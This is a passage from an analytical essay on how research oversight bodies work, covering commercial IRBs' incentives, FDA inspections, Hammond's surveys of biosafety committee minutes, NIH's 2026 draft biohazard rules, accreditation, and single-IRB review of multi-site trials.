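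A board that charges the same fee whether or not it approves a study still has a financial incentive to approve, because it depends on repeat business. Suppose a client sends a board 20 studies a year, and refusing one makes the client 25 percentage points more likely to leave. The refusal then costs the board an average of five fees a year. Suppose also that the board reviews 1,000 studies a year and would lose all of them if it were found to have approved a seriously flawed study. Refusing such a study would make financial sense only if the board thought the chance of being found out was above one in 200.

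The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how much an independent board's caution could depend on whether anyone checks its work. Many board members would still refuse a dangerous study, whatever it cost. The average board has about a one in 2,200 chance of an FDA restriction each year. A board that approved an obviously dangerous trial would run a higher risk, though it is hard to guess how much higher, and it might also face a lawsuit.

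A non-profit board that pays its staff from fees would also lose the same five fees. This supports the debate's defender of commercial boards, who argues that tax status is the wrong thing to look at. The defender adds that no data link a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews, and that the record of regulatory actions and accreditation suggests for-profit boards are at least as good as many academic ones.

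Independent boards also have practical advantages. Several of GAO's experts said that these boards meet more often, pay their members and can afford more staff, while university boards rely on unpaid faculty with other work. One expert said that boards backed by private equity had well-trained staff, which gave people a high level of trust in their reviews. Two boards without such backing credited the private equity-backed boards with training people across the field. Independent boards also don't share a university's interest in gaining grants, patents and prestige.

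Independent boards are faster. In GAO's sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, and two affiliated boards took about 18. Much of an affiliated board's 18 weeks may be spent waiting for the next meeting, so speed alone is not evidence of carelessness. But university boards also spend time improving a study's design, and some universities send the protocol to a separate scientific committee. A sponsor that moves to an independent board may lose that scrutiny.

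Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the emphasis on profit or speed had made boards with private equity backing less attentive to harm. GAO was reporting its interviewees' opinions, but critics have presented them as GAO's own findings. Arnold Ventures attributes the warning to GAO itself, and *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, treats the phrase "beholden to their clients" as one of the report's findings.

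### What inspections can settle

FDA inspections are one check on the claim that independent boards are as good as affiliated ones. Between fiscal 2010 and 2021, inspectors found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all inspections. The rate was highest, at 10%, for what GAO calls private boards, which belong to businesses or research foundations that don't provide medical care.

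These figures are evidence against the claim that commercial boards have a better regulatory record, but the difference is small and may be due to chance. There are few independent boards, so 7% probably represents only a handful of inspections with serious findings. If FDA had inspected them 70 times, for example, 7% would be five inspections, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%.

FDA also gives priority to boards that handle many protocols and considers earlier findings, so the boards it visits are not a random sample of either group. Its formal letters mostly cite poor minutes and missing procedures, so a higher rate of official action doesn't necessarily mean that a board approves more dangerous studies. If anything, well-staffed commercial boards should do better on paperwork, which makes their results mildly surprising.

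OHRP's inspections are even less useful for the comparison. Its officials considered their authority over independent boards unclear until revisions to the Common Rule, finalised in 2018, allowed routine inspections of those boards. They completed the first such inspection in 2022 and found noncompliance. One inspection is too few to draw a conclusion about an industry from, especially since half of OHRP's routine inspections of other institutions had also found noncompliance.

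Four of the five affiliated boards in GAO's sample said that they or their institution made routine site visits to see how studies were being run, compared with two of the six independent boards. Senator Warren's office describes the other four independent boards as failing to monitor research effectively. But federal rules don't require routine visits, and none of those four affiliated boards made them when reviewing studies for other institutions.

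So the difference seems to depend more on distance than on profit. A university can send someone across campus to look at consent forms, while a board that oversees a trial in 60 cities has to rely on others. Two of the independent boards said they expected sponsors to oversee the sites and report problems. The FDA requires sponsors to monitor their trials, but a board that relies on this monitoring depends on a company that wants the trial to continue.

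The evidence still lacks the most important comparison, between commercial and university boards. GAO's undercover test included only independent boards, so it cannot show whether university boards would have done better. Nobody has surveyed members of commercial boards about pressure from management the way Campbell's team surveyed academics, and the largest companies have declined to let researchers watch their meetings. Sending the same flawed protocol to both kinds of board would do more to settle the argument than further inspections of their minutes.

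### The effect of concentration

With so few large boards left, a sponsor has fewer places to take a refused protocol, which limits board shopping. Concentration may also strengthen the two companies against their clients. A dissatisfied drugmaker that leaves WCG will probably end up at Advarra, and will gain little if both apply similar standards. But two companies competing for the same customers can each feel pressure to be more accommodating than the other.

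The clearest disadvantage is that regulators would find it hard to punish either company. When FDA restricted Coast, sponsors could switch to other boards. The same restrictions on WCG or Advarra would delay a large share of the country's drug trials, and the main alternative, a single competitor, might not have enough staff to take them over. FDA could still restrict one type of review, as it did with Coast, or one of a company's boards. But the threat of closing a review company, which should worry its owners most, becomes less credible as the company grows.

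## What the records of biosafety committees show

NIH does not inspect biosafety committees the way FDA and OHRP inspect IRBs. Jessica Tucker, a senior official in NIH's science policy office, said in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) that the agency doesn't conduct audits "because that isn't really our role as a funder". Without inspection results, outsiders have had to judge IBCs mainly by their paperwork, especially their meeting minutes. The NIH Guidelines require institutions to give those minutes to any member of the public who asks.

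Minutes can show that members met, what they approved and, if the note-taker was conscientious, what worried them. But minutes are a poor guide to how well a committee judges risk, because a committee that works carefully but writes little down can leave much the same records as one that does nothing.

### A request to 390 committees

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a group campaigning against biological weapons, faxed about 390 biosafety committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. He wanted information about weapons research, but found that many institutions wouldn't send minutes or didn't have any. According to *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), 82% of public universities, 79% of private ones and 45% of biotechnology companies eventually replied. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones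 sent minutes that showed the committee reviewing a protocol.

Several universities told Field that their committees had been working without meeting. Tulane's committee worked by telephone and email until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 protocols in three and a half years, but its only records of those reviews were approval letters. Rockefeller University reported 161 protocols but only one set of minutes.

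Hammond (2007) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* that Rockefeller's committee had met once in 2003, to review a single project, and before that in 1998. His account and the university's can both be true, since members could have voted on the other protocols by email. Those votes would have given the committee some say over each experiment, but NIH's view was that committees had to convene, because otherwise there would be no meeting for the public to attend and no minutes. A member with a vague doubt is also less likely to pursue it by email than in a room with colleagues who might share it.

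Some of the other replies are harder to defend. Utah State University listed at least 48 protocols that its committee had approved before the committee was organised. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair, a junior faculty member, wrote that he alone had approved every protocol for the past year. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory for Hammond's benefit. AlphaVax, a vaccine company with about $42 million in NIH grants, recorded in July 2006 that its committee had "met and reviewed" an amendment, although the committee had not met for three years.

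### Grants with no matching review

In 2006 Hammond asked every committee registered with NIH for three years of minutes. He analysed the replies with Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute. They picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher, searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory, and looked in the minutes for a review of each grant.

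| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| A review of every such grant | 2 |
| A review of at least half of them | 11 |
| A review of fewer than half | 28 |
| No review of any of them | 27 |
| No such grants in the databases | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that the grants and reviews couldn't be fully matched at 98% of the institutions. That figure includes 32 institutions that had no grants to match. Of the other 68, 66 lacked a full match, and 27 (40%) had no matching review at all.

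Hammond and Race's test measures whether an outsider could confirm from the records that review had taken place, and at nearly all of these institutions an outsider could not. It does not show that 40% of them let dangerous work go ahead unreviewed. Hammond and Race also found that 73% of the 100 institutions did not routinely name the microbes in their minutes, although NIH had told them to. If a committee recorded a review of "protocol 2005-17", nobody could match it to a grant for research on plague. The databases contained only a sketch of each project, so Hammond and Race may also have misjudged which projects needed a level 3 laboratory.

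Hammond says that a relatively small number of committees met regularly and reviewed research, but he does not say how many seldom or never met. The most alarming case he describes is the University of Georgia, whose committee was responsible for a government poultry laboratory where scientists were reconstructing major genes of the 1918 influenza virus. The committee had not reviewed those experiments, and it seems to have held its first meeting in March 2006, a few days after Hammond asked for its minutes a second time.

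Hammond was campaigning for fewer laboratories and stricter rules, so he told Congress about the worst committees he had found. His standard for openness was also demanding. Fewer than 5% of the 439 committees in the 2006 survey gave what the Sunshine Project considered an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. Race reached a similar conclusion. The abstract of her Stanford talk, CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), calls for the "immediate improvement or replacement" of the system. She was Hammond's collaborator, so her agreement adds little independent support.

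Surveys that another group of researchers sent to hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 provide better corroboration. Undark reports that many of the committees that answered were not training their members, and that many let some members approve research without the full committee, which NIH does not allow. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure that the relevant experiments reached the committee. Institutions have little reason to invent such failings, and those that didn't reply may well have been worse.

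Biosafety professionals tend to dislike Hammond's methods more than his findings. David Gillum, a past president of their main US association, told Undark that much of what Hammond said made sense. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, said that in her experience few institutions had weak programmes, and that complacency was against an institution's own interests. Her experience may not be representative, because her clients are presumably organisations that care enough about biosafety to hire a consultant.

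### What NIH did about it

NIH officials thought many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which were broad enough to allow several readings. In May 2004, after several queries about minutes, NIH's Amy Patterson sent every committee a memorandum titled *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*. Tulane and Rockefeller said they began meeting in person after the new guidance, and Emory University's full committee began to vote on protocols. A fax from an outsider and a memo from the funder were enough to change how some committees worked, which suggests that many had been careless rather than defiant.

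NIH was lenient even when an institution had more serious lapses. In July 2004 Hammond complained about the Institute for Genomic Research, later part of the Venter Institute, whose committee had met only twice. When NIH asked for an explanation, the institute admitted that nine projects had not gone through proper review, but said another 116 genetic engineering projects didn't need review. The committee then reviewed the nine in January 2005, including work with the whole genomes of the bacteria that cause plague and glanders. NIH thanked the institute for its "attention to compliance" and closed the case. By Hammond's account, NIH did not check the claim about the other 116, and 18 months later the institute had no minutes of any further meeting.

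By 2005, NIH's biotechnology office had cut off funds only once in about 30 years, when a professor took a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review. NIH did remind institutions of the penalties and announce a round of site visits. It has sometimes been stricter. Some time after 2007, for example, it decided that Virginia Tech's committee wasn't working properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired that committee, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their plans weren't good enough while he was seeking tenure, which depended on senior colleagues' approval. He came to think that biosafety committees can work if the chair is committed and the university backs them.

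NIH has much less power over companies. In November 2006 Hammond complained about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to send minutes. Ten months later, eight had sent some and 17 had withdrawn from NIH's register. A company that gets no NIH money for this kind of work registers voluntarily and can leave at any time, so asking it to obey the rules may only lead it to withdraw.

Of the 20 largest independent biotechnology companies in 2004, five had registered committees, and only two of those released their minutes. Both were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has required compliance with NIH's rules since the 1970s, regardless of who funds the research. The ordinance is the obvious explanation for the release, though two companies are too few to prove much.

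### Texas A&M's unreported infections

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from livestock, through an experiment with an aerosol chamber. The bacterium is on the federal list of dangerous agents, so the university had to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It failed to report both the infection and several workers' exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The researcher also didn't have federal permission to handle the brucellosis bacterium.

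CDC made a routine inspection later that year and missed all of this. The facts came out because Hammond asked for the university's accident records under the Texas public records law. Texas A&M first sent him one page, then released about 3,000 after months of correspondence that came to involve the county's district attorney. CDC went back in April and July 2007, found further violations and suspended the university's certificate for work with listed agents. *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (Gottron and Shea, 2009) gives the reported reasons as late reporting of exposures and allowing workers without security clearance access to the agents.

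A committee that reviews plans is unlikely to learn about an accident that a laboratory keeps quiet. CDC had a much better chance, because it inspected each facility at least once every three years and was backed by legal penalties. But it announced its visits, and Texas A&M was not candid with the inspectors. Critics of IBCs often propose replacing the NIH Guidelines with binding law. The Select Agent Program's rules were legally binding, yet federal auditors found that 11 of the 15 universities and all eight of the state, local, private or commercial laboratories they examined did not fully comply.

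The publicity about Texas A&M seems to have frightened other laboratories into reporting. Hammond found at least seven reports to CDC from Texas in 2007. Two universities with long-standing programmes on tularaemia and anthrax sent him accident reports that all dated from after the Texas A&M story, and said they had no record of any earlier incident, however small. It is much more likely that they had not been writing accidents down than that they had had none before the spring of 2007.

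### Boston University's chimeric virus

Openness and extra layers of local review did not prevent a dispute at Boston University over an approved experiment. The university runs a laboratory at the highest containment level, and after long local opposition it promised full transparency and began posting all its IBC minutes online. City rules also require an independent committee, convened by the Boston Public Health Commission, to approve any work at biosafety levels 3 and 4.

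In October 2022 a team at the university posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus. They had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original 2020 strain to find out whether the spike made Omicron milder. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. The university's IBC and the city commission had both approved the work. An official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had funded the laboratory, then said publicly that the team's grant applications and progress reports hadn't made clear that it planned experiments of this kind. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and had met all its obligations, and that the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain.

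Both local bodies followed their procedures, and there is no sign that the virus escaped or harmed anyone. The dispute was over whether anyone should make the virus at all, which containment review doesn't settle. The university compared the hybrid with the original strain, while its critics compared it with Omicron, the strain then infecting people. Federal policy at the time called for special review of experiments expected to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, but that review depended on someone telling the funder. Posting minutes didn't solve this, because the people who needed to know weren't reading them.

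### What posted minutes can show

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires all institutions under the NIH Guidelines to post the minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after 1 June 2025 on a public website, as Boston University did voluntarily. Before that date, groups such as U.S. Right to Know had to collect minutes through freedom of information requests.

Getting biosafety committee minutes directly from an institution can take months. In October 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in and around New York City for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent anything. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months.

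Undark's reporter observed three meetings, and the discussions were livelier than Hammond's account suggests. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which laboratories use to carry genes into cells, belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. NYU Langone's committee considered whether a laboratory's precautions were adequate for a coronavirus strain adapted to infect mice. At Columbia, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had a good enough way of keeping them apart. This question was more pointed than the comments Lidz's team heard from community members on IRBs, which were mostly about consent forms, but the Columbia member had a background in clinical research.

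Three meetings are a tiny sample, and it is biased in the committees' favor because they come from the half of the institutions that let a reporter in. Everyone also knew the reporter was there. At NYU Langone, a press officer and a member of the legal department sat in a room with the reporter while the committee met online. Undark describes debates about the conditions for approval but no rejected proposals.

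Posted minutes make larger samples possible, but refusals will still be hard to study. If IBCs refuse about 2% of protocols, as the animal committees did, a reader would need to read about 150 protocols to have a 95% chance of finding at least one refusal. The Medical College of Wisconsin's committee handled about 63 protocols a year in the early 2000s, so a committee of that size would take more than two years to review that many. To compare refusal rates between committees, a researcher would need thousands of protocols. As with IRBs, a count of refusals would also leave out the protocols that staff improved or talked a researcher out of before the meeting.

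NIH could make better use of the minutes by repeating Hammond and Race's matching test. It already knows which of its grants involve dangerous microbes, so it could check each one against the minutes on the institution's website and ask the university about any grant with no matching review. This would cost almost nothing and would help with the hardest of the five conditions, that someone detects work that bypasses the board. It would fail if committees kept leaving the names of microbes out of their minutes. NIH has published a template for minutes, but for now it only recommends using it, and institutions may redact what they post.

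Some objections to this much openness are reasonable. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark she supported transparency as long as it did not endanger security, intellectual property or a researcher's personal safety. Virologists received threats during the Covid-19 pandemic, so her last concern is serious. Hammond, who had filed more than 1,000 requests for such records, thought institutions could address the security concerns by blacking out details such as room numbers. That would not protect a researcher whose name appears beside the word "coronavirus", but a committee can replace names with numbers, as the Medical College of Georgia's did.

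### The July 2026 policy

IBCs were set up to keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory. In 2003 a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed that they also become the first tier of review for dual-use research, meaning experiments that someone could misuse to cause harm, such as making a microbe resistant to vaccines. One panel member explained that IBCs see research at its earliest stage. Hammond's survey, published soon afterwards, persuaded several scientists that the committees weren't ready for the job. Even so, a 2024 federal policy gave the investigator and a review body at the institution the first judgement about whether an experiment was of concern. In May 2025 an executive order called for that policy to be revised or replaced.

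The government-wide policy of 20 July 2026 takes the most contentious decisions away from institutions. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading, and for certain research abroad. Borderline projects go to federal and third-party reviewers. NIH has kept its earlier pause on all work identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until it sets out how it will apply the policy.

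No local body can approve research that falls under the ban, which makes the ban a stricter control than any IBC. But it also delays work that only might be dangerous, including some research on vaccines and on how viruses are evolving. If the pause lasts, laboratories may drop such projects, and nobody will keep a record of the lost research.

Outside reviewers can also judge only the experiments they know about. The dispute in Boston arose because the funder learned of the experiment from a preprint. A scientist who believes her hybrid is less dangerous than its parent strain may not think to refer it, so the new reviewers will depend on researchers and local committees to recognise borderline cases.

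### NIH's draft rules for biohazards

NIH's draft replacement for the Guidelines, published on 19 August 2026, covers the much larger body of work that would stay with IBCs. The table compares its main provisions with the current rules. The last column is an assessment of who would gain control.

| | Current Guidelines | Draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Engineered genetic material | Biomedical laboratory work with any biohazard, including natural pathogens and toxins, but not engineered plants | The committee reviews more |
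| Institution's commitment | Registers its committee and updates the list of members every year | Gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve every four years | More NIH control, if NIH checks |
| Minutes | Posted online in any format | Posted online in a compulsory format | Easier outside scrutiny |
| Accident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's website, including minor ones | More public scrutiny |
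| Minor accidents at level 2 | Any overt exposure goes to NIH | Only those that need specific medical treatment go to NIH | Less for NIH to see directly |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | NIH approves first requests for the two highest risk groups, and the committee decides the rest | The committee decides more |
| Review by some members for the whole committee | Forbidden | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work | A few members decide more |

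The wider scope would close a gap in the current Guidelines, which cover engineered strains of tuberculosis but not natural ones, though a natural strain can kill a laboratory worker as easily. Many institutions already send both kinds of work to their IBC. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) found that 60% of committees reviewed only recombinant DNA research. By 2006 only a third of Hammond's 100 institutions did so, but all of them had high-containment laboratories, so their committees would be expected to review a wider range of work. The draft would add considerable work for institutions that have kept to the minimum.

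Delegated review is meant to free up the full committee's time. Under the draft, one or a few members could approve research with, for example, well-characterised cell lines or unmodified microbes from the second-lowest risk group. The surveys of 2002 to 2010 found that many committees already did something similar in breach of the rules, so the draft would partly legalise existing practice. This seems sensible, because a full committee that spends its meeting on routine cell cultures has less time for H5N1, and most members of large IRBs say little about most protocols anyway. The risk lies in deciding which protocols are routine. At North Carolina State, one junior professor approved everything for a year and reported that nothing had needed the committee's attention.

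The change to containment is more worrying. NIH would still decide the first request to use a lower level for an agent in the two highest risk groups, but once it had approved one, a committee could approve later requests for the same agent itself. In 2005 and 2006 the committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison let researchers handle complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at level 3, although the Guidelines required level 4. The university's spokesman told The Scientist that nobody had tried to evade the rules, and that the problem came to light when the university wanted to move the work to a level 2 laboratory. A good committee can misread a technical rule, and an outside reviewer may notice the mistake when considering a request to lower containment. The draft would require that outside review only for the first request, even though a second laboratory's experiment may differ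 from the first in ways that matter.

The written assurance would bring IBCs closer to IRBs, whose institutions have long had to give one, but it may add less outside control than it appears to. OHRP approved an assurance from a company that GAO had invented, because nobody checked whether it was true. The draft asks for somewhat more, since an institution would also have to make information about its policies and procedures available. Whether NIH reads that information will matter more than whether it has a signed assurance.

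Public accident reports could make laboratories less open about accidents. Hammond warned Congress that his own list was mostly skewed towards institutions that were more open about them. If journalists and neighbours treat a long list as a sign of a dangerous laboratory, staff will learn to describe a needle-stick as a near miss. NIH could counter this by visiting large laboratories that report nothing for five years and treating them as more suspicious than those with long lists.

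Some scientists oppose stricter rules on principle. Emmett Barkley, who directed laboratory safety at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, argued in 2005 that regulating the committees might make scientists less willing to discuss hazards openly. Others object to delay. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, said the city's extra review sometimes frustrated scientists and did not necessarily make anyone safer. The city's health commission replied that its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone cannot. These arguments were about earlier rules, but the same disagreement applies to a draft that would send many more protocols to committees.

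Critics on the other side say that NIH is the wrong body to enforce biosafety standards because it pays for the research. David Clem, a Cambridge city councillor, complained in 1976 that one agency would "initiate, fund, and encourage research" and also regulate it. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has sat on its IBC for two decades, wants binding rules and an independent federal agency to enforce them. The draft provides for neither; compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding, and would still extend to privately funded work at institutions that receive it.

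The rules would still not cover laboratories with no NIH money, and NIH is asking for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. Seventeen of the 40 companies that Hammond complained about responded by leaving the register. According to *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, a 2024 proposal, even a new agency could only invite privately funded laboratories to take part unless Congress passed a law.

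## Whether accreditation and central review improved matters

Reformers in the United States have mainly tried two ways of improving IRBs. One is accreditation, in which a private body certifies that an institution's protections for research subjects meet the body's standards. Supporters hope that accreditation makes boards better. The other is the single-IRB requirement, under which one board reviews a study for all participating sites. Federal agencies introduced it mostly to make review faster.

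### How a programme earns accreditation

The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) is the only active accreditor in the country. It prefers to accredit an institution's whole programme, including its policies, staff and researchers, rather than the board alone. An applicant first compares its practices with each of AAHRPP's standards and fixes any gaps. It then submits its written policies, and a reviewer asks for changes until the policies match the standards.

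Next, a team of peers visits for two to four days, in person or remotely, to interview key staff and read records such as minutes, protocols and consent forms. The institution then has about a month to correct errors in the team's draft report and describe what it has fixed. A council of experienced site visitors decides on accreditation. Initial accreditation lasts three years. Each renewal lasts five and requires a new self-assessment and visit. Between reviews, the institution must report any government sanction, lawsuit or bad press about its protections within 48 hours.

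According to GAO, the initial accreditation fee ranges from about $13,000 to $91,000, depending on the number of active protocols, and annual fees then range from about $6,000 to $28,000. About 200 US organisations are accredited, while roughly 1,800 run review boards. But AAHRPP says all the major independent boards are accredited, so accredited boards handle a much larger share of drug research than these numbers suggest. For the same reason, accreditation does little to help a sponsor or volunteer choose between the major independent boards.

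The institutions AAHRPP judges also pay it, so it has an organisational conflict of interest much like that of an independent board. It bars its representatives from reviewing an organisation they have had ties to in the past two years, or one within 150 miles of their employer. Like the federal rule on board members' conflicts, these restrictions cover individuals but not AAHRPP's own interest in keeping its clients.

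### Do accredited boards judge better?

Accredited boards told GAO that the process had helped them meet the regulations and find things to improve, though boards that have paid for accreditation have some reason to speak well of it. Two of GAO's experts and two of the organisations it interviewed called accreditation the hallmark of quality in the field. Two unaccredited boards said they could meet the federal requirements without the expense, and OHRP and FDA officials said there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

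Some of the experts, along with an OHRP official and an NIH official, said accreditation concentrates on policies and paperwork, without auditing meetings or decisions or talking to research participants. This may be slightly unfair, because AAHRPP's visitors do read minutes and protocols. They would probably have noticed that Johns Hopkins had no minutes for most of its recent meetings. They would be less likely to catch a board like Coast, whose minutes recorded its approval of GAO's fictitious device. The interview study *From anonymity to "open doors"* also found that accreditation sets standards for formal mechanisms but leaves out much of how a board's staff do their jobs.

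A comparison of accredited and unaccredited boards would help, but nobody seems to have published one, and it would be easy to misread. Suppose accreditation changes nothing, but half of all boards are well funded and miss 10% of serious flaws, while the rest are poorly funded and miss 30%. If 20% of the well-funded boards get accredited but only 2% of the others, accredited boards would miss about 12% of serious flaws and unaccredited boards about 21%. Accreditation would look very effective even though the whole difference came from funding.

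One way around this would be to compare programmes that barely passed with programmes that barely failed, since the two groups should be similar. AAHRPP could do this, but outsiders can't, because it doesn't reveal which applicants it has put on hold or turned down. For the same reason, a volunteer can't tell a hospital that failed from one that never applied. An accredited programme whose renewal is in trouble stays on the public list unless AAHRPP puts it on probation or revokes its accreditation.

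The government could require every board to be accredited, as it considered doing when it revised the Common Rule. SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee, thinks accreditation would arguably make boards more effective, but a mandate would probably close many small ones. Its example is colleges without a medical school, whose boards review social research that often has no outside funding. Closing those boards might not endanger anyone, but it would send more work to the large boards that remain.

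New Zealand gives researchers a stronger incentive to use accredited committees. According to *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* (2008), researchers there need an accredited committee's approval to use data from the national health information service. People injured in a study without that approval may also not be eligible for the country's no-fault compensation, which is harder to defend because the injured volunteers bear part of the penalty.

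Administrators can be certified individually, much as programmes are accredited, by passing an exam that covers the regulations and how to run a board and costs at least $300. GAO cites a 2019 RAND study in which 52% of administrators had passed one. Five of the 11 boards in GAO's sample required certification for certain posts, but FDA officials said there was no evidence that it improved review. Administrators who know the rules should make fewer procedural mistakes, but the exam is less likely to help with the comparison of risks and benefits that Lidz's team found boards neglecting, because that is the board members' job.

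### One board for all the sites

The argument for central review was based on the kind of duplication and disagreement found in the multi-site comparisons. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* adds that separate reviews can lead hospitals to treat patients in the same trial differently without ethical justification. On 25 January 2018, NIH began to require a single IRB for most of the multi-site studies it funds. On 20 January 2020, the Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally supported research involving more than one US institution.

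The other institutions sign a reliance agreement accepting the chosen board's decision. More than 1,080 organisations have signed a standard version, SMART IRB, which NIH funded. But under eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, each institution is still responsible for protecting the people it enrols. Much of the trouble with the reform comes from institutions keeping this responsibility after giving up the decision.

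FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar requirement for the trials FDA regulates. The agency expected trials to start earlier and sponsors to spend less effort reconciling different boards' decisions. In February 2026, *Cooperative research* in the Code of Federal Regulations still had its old wording, under which institutions "may use joint review" but don't have to. Privately funded drug trials can therefore still go to a separate board at each hospital, though many sponsors already choose a central one.

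### Time and cost

*Transitioning to the NIH Single IRB Model* (Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known test of the new arrangement, a pilot in an influenza vaccine trial. Sites that accepted the single board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days without it. DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* uses these figures to argue for central review. But 13 sites accepted the single board and only one did not, so the 121 days may just reflect one slow hospital. The single board's sites were also faster than a published average of 103 days for academic medical centres, which is a fairer comparison but shows a smaller gain. The pilot cost more than the estimates for local review, although nobody had good baseline figures.

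An abstract from AACI, an association of cancer centres, compares start-up times at one centre. There, 41 studies reviewed by an outside board took 79 working days to start up, while 41 reviewed by the centre's own board took 114. This comparison is more balanced, but the centre didn't assign studies to boards at random, and simpler studies may have gone to the outside board.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, which covers a European study of brain injury, found however that central approval took longer than local approval, with a median of 138 days against 50. Countries with central review may be slower for other reasons, and only ten centres used local review alone. Comparing the central systems with each other is more informative. Approval took 98 days where one central decision covered the whole country, and 189 days where each hospital then carried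 out its own extensive review.

American hospitals often add such a review. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop at which 63 invited specialists discussed why the single IRB remained difficult. Most institutions that rely on an outside board still want their own submission. Some only check that the investigator is qualified and the pharmacy can handle the study, but others repeat nearly the whole ethical review. The lead researcher often has to relay messages between the board and every site, usually without extra staff. For low-risk studies, which most local boards approve within two weeks, the participants thought the new arrangement often took more work than the old one. SMART IRB's leaders organised the workshop and had reason to want the reform to succeed, which makes the complaints more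 credible.

Other evidence also suggests that hospitals, rather than the board, cause much of the delay. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* followed 85 sites using the same board. Midwestern sites completed their local step an average of 129 days sooner than Southern ones. Sites that used the SMART IRB agreement, which was meant to save time, had the longest median waits. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the first hospital took 11 months to get approval through a reliance arrangement, while later hospitals averaged one month. A single IRB may therefore save the most time in large trials, where many later sites benefit from the slow first approval.

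Faster approval doesn't always make a trial start sooner, because sites may still be waiting for a signed contract. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* looked at large heart trials from 2004 to 2012. About half the sites had regulatory approval before they had a signed contract, and those sites waited a median of 46 more days for the contract.

People still disagree about whether the reform worked. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) disputes the claim that the single-IRB rule ended the delays from multiple reviews. He attributes that claim to Min-Fu Tsan, who studied research injuries at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Pearce is not neutral, since he wants dying patients to have more say over the risks they take, but the workshop's findings support him on this point. He also cites a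 scheme called "Real-Time IRB" that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to about 19. That reduction is about as large as the one in the influenza pilot, which suggests that boards can save as much time by changing their own procedures.

None of these studies tested whether a single board is better at spotting a dangerous protocol.

### One mistake at every site

A single board removes disagreement between sites, but its mistakes affect every site. The table shows what would happen to a study planned for 20 hospitals if each board approved 90% of sound protocols and 20% of seriously flawed ones, independently of the others.

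| | 20 local boards | One board for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed study: average number of sites that run it | 4 | 4 |
| Flawed study: chance that it runs nowhere | 1% | 80% |
| Flawed study: chance that it runs at all 20 sites | Almost zero | 20% |
| Sound study: average number of sites that run it | 18 | 18 |
| Sound study: chance that it runs nowhere | Almost zero | 10% |
| Sound study: chance that it runs at all 20 sites | 12% | 90% |

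On average, the same number of hospitals run the flawed study under local boards as under a single board. Local boards nearly always let it go ahead at a few hospitals, while a single board usually stops it but occasionally lets it run at all of them. The difference is smaller in practice because real boards' decisions are not fully independent.

Central review protects more people only if the central board is better than the average local one. It might well be, because a sponsor that pays for one review instead of 20 can afford a more thorough one. If the board approved 10% of flawed protocols instead of 20%, a flawed study would run at two of the 20 hospitals on average instead of four.

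The 20 local boards do have one advantage that the averages don't show. At least one of them would almost certainly refuse the flawed protocol, and the other 19 could learn of the flaw if anyone passed on its reasons. The single-IRB system could recover some of this benefit by inviting each hospital to send objections before the board votes. That would take less work than having each hospital repeat the review, and it would give the hospital a say in a study for which it remains responsible.

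Central review also makes board shopping harder, because a sponsor can no longer drop the hospitals whose boards object and continue at the rest. For federally supported studies, the funding agency either names the board or must approve the lead institution's choice. But in a privately funded trial the sponsor usually chooses the board, and one lenient board would now be enough to clear the trial at every hospital willing to rely on it.

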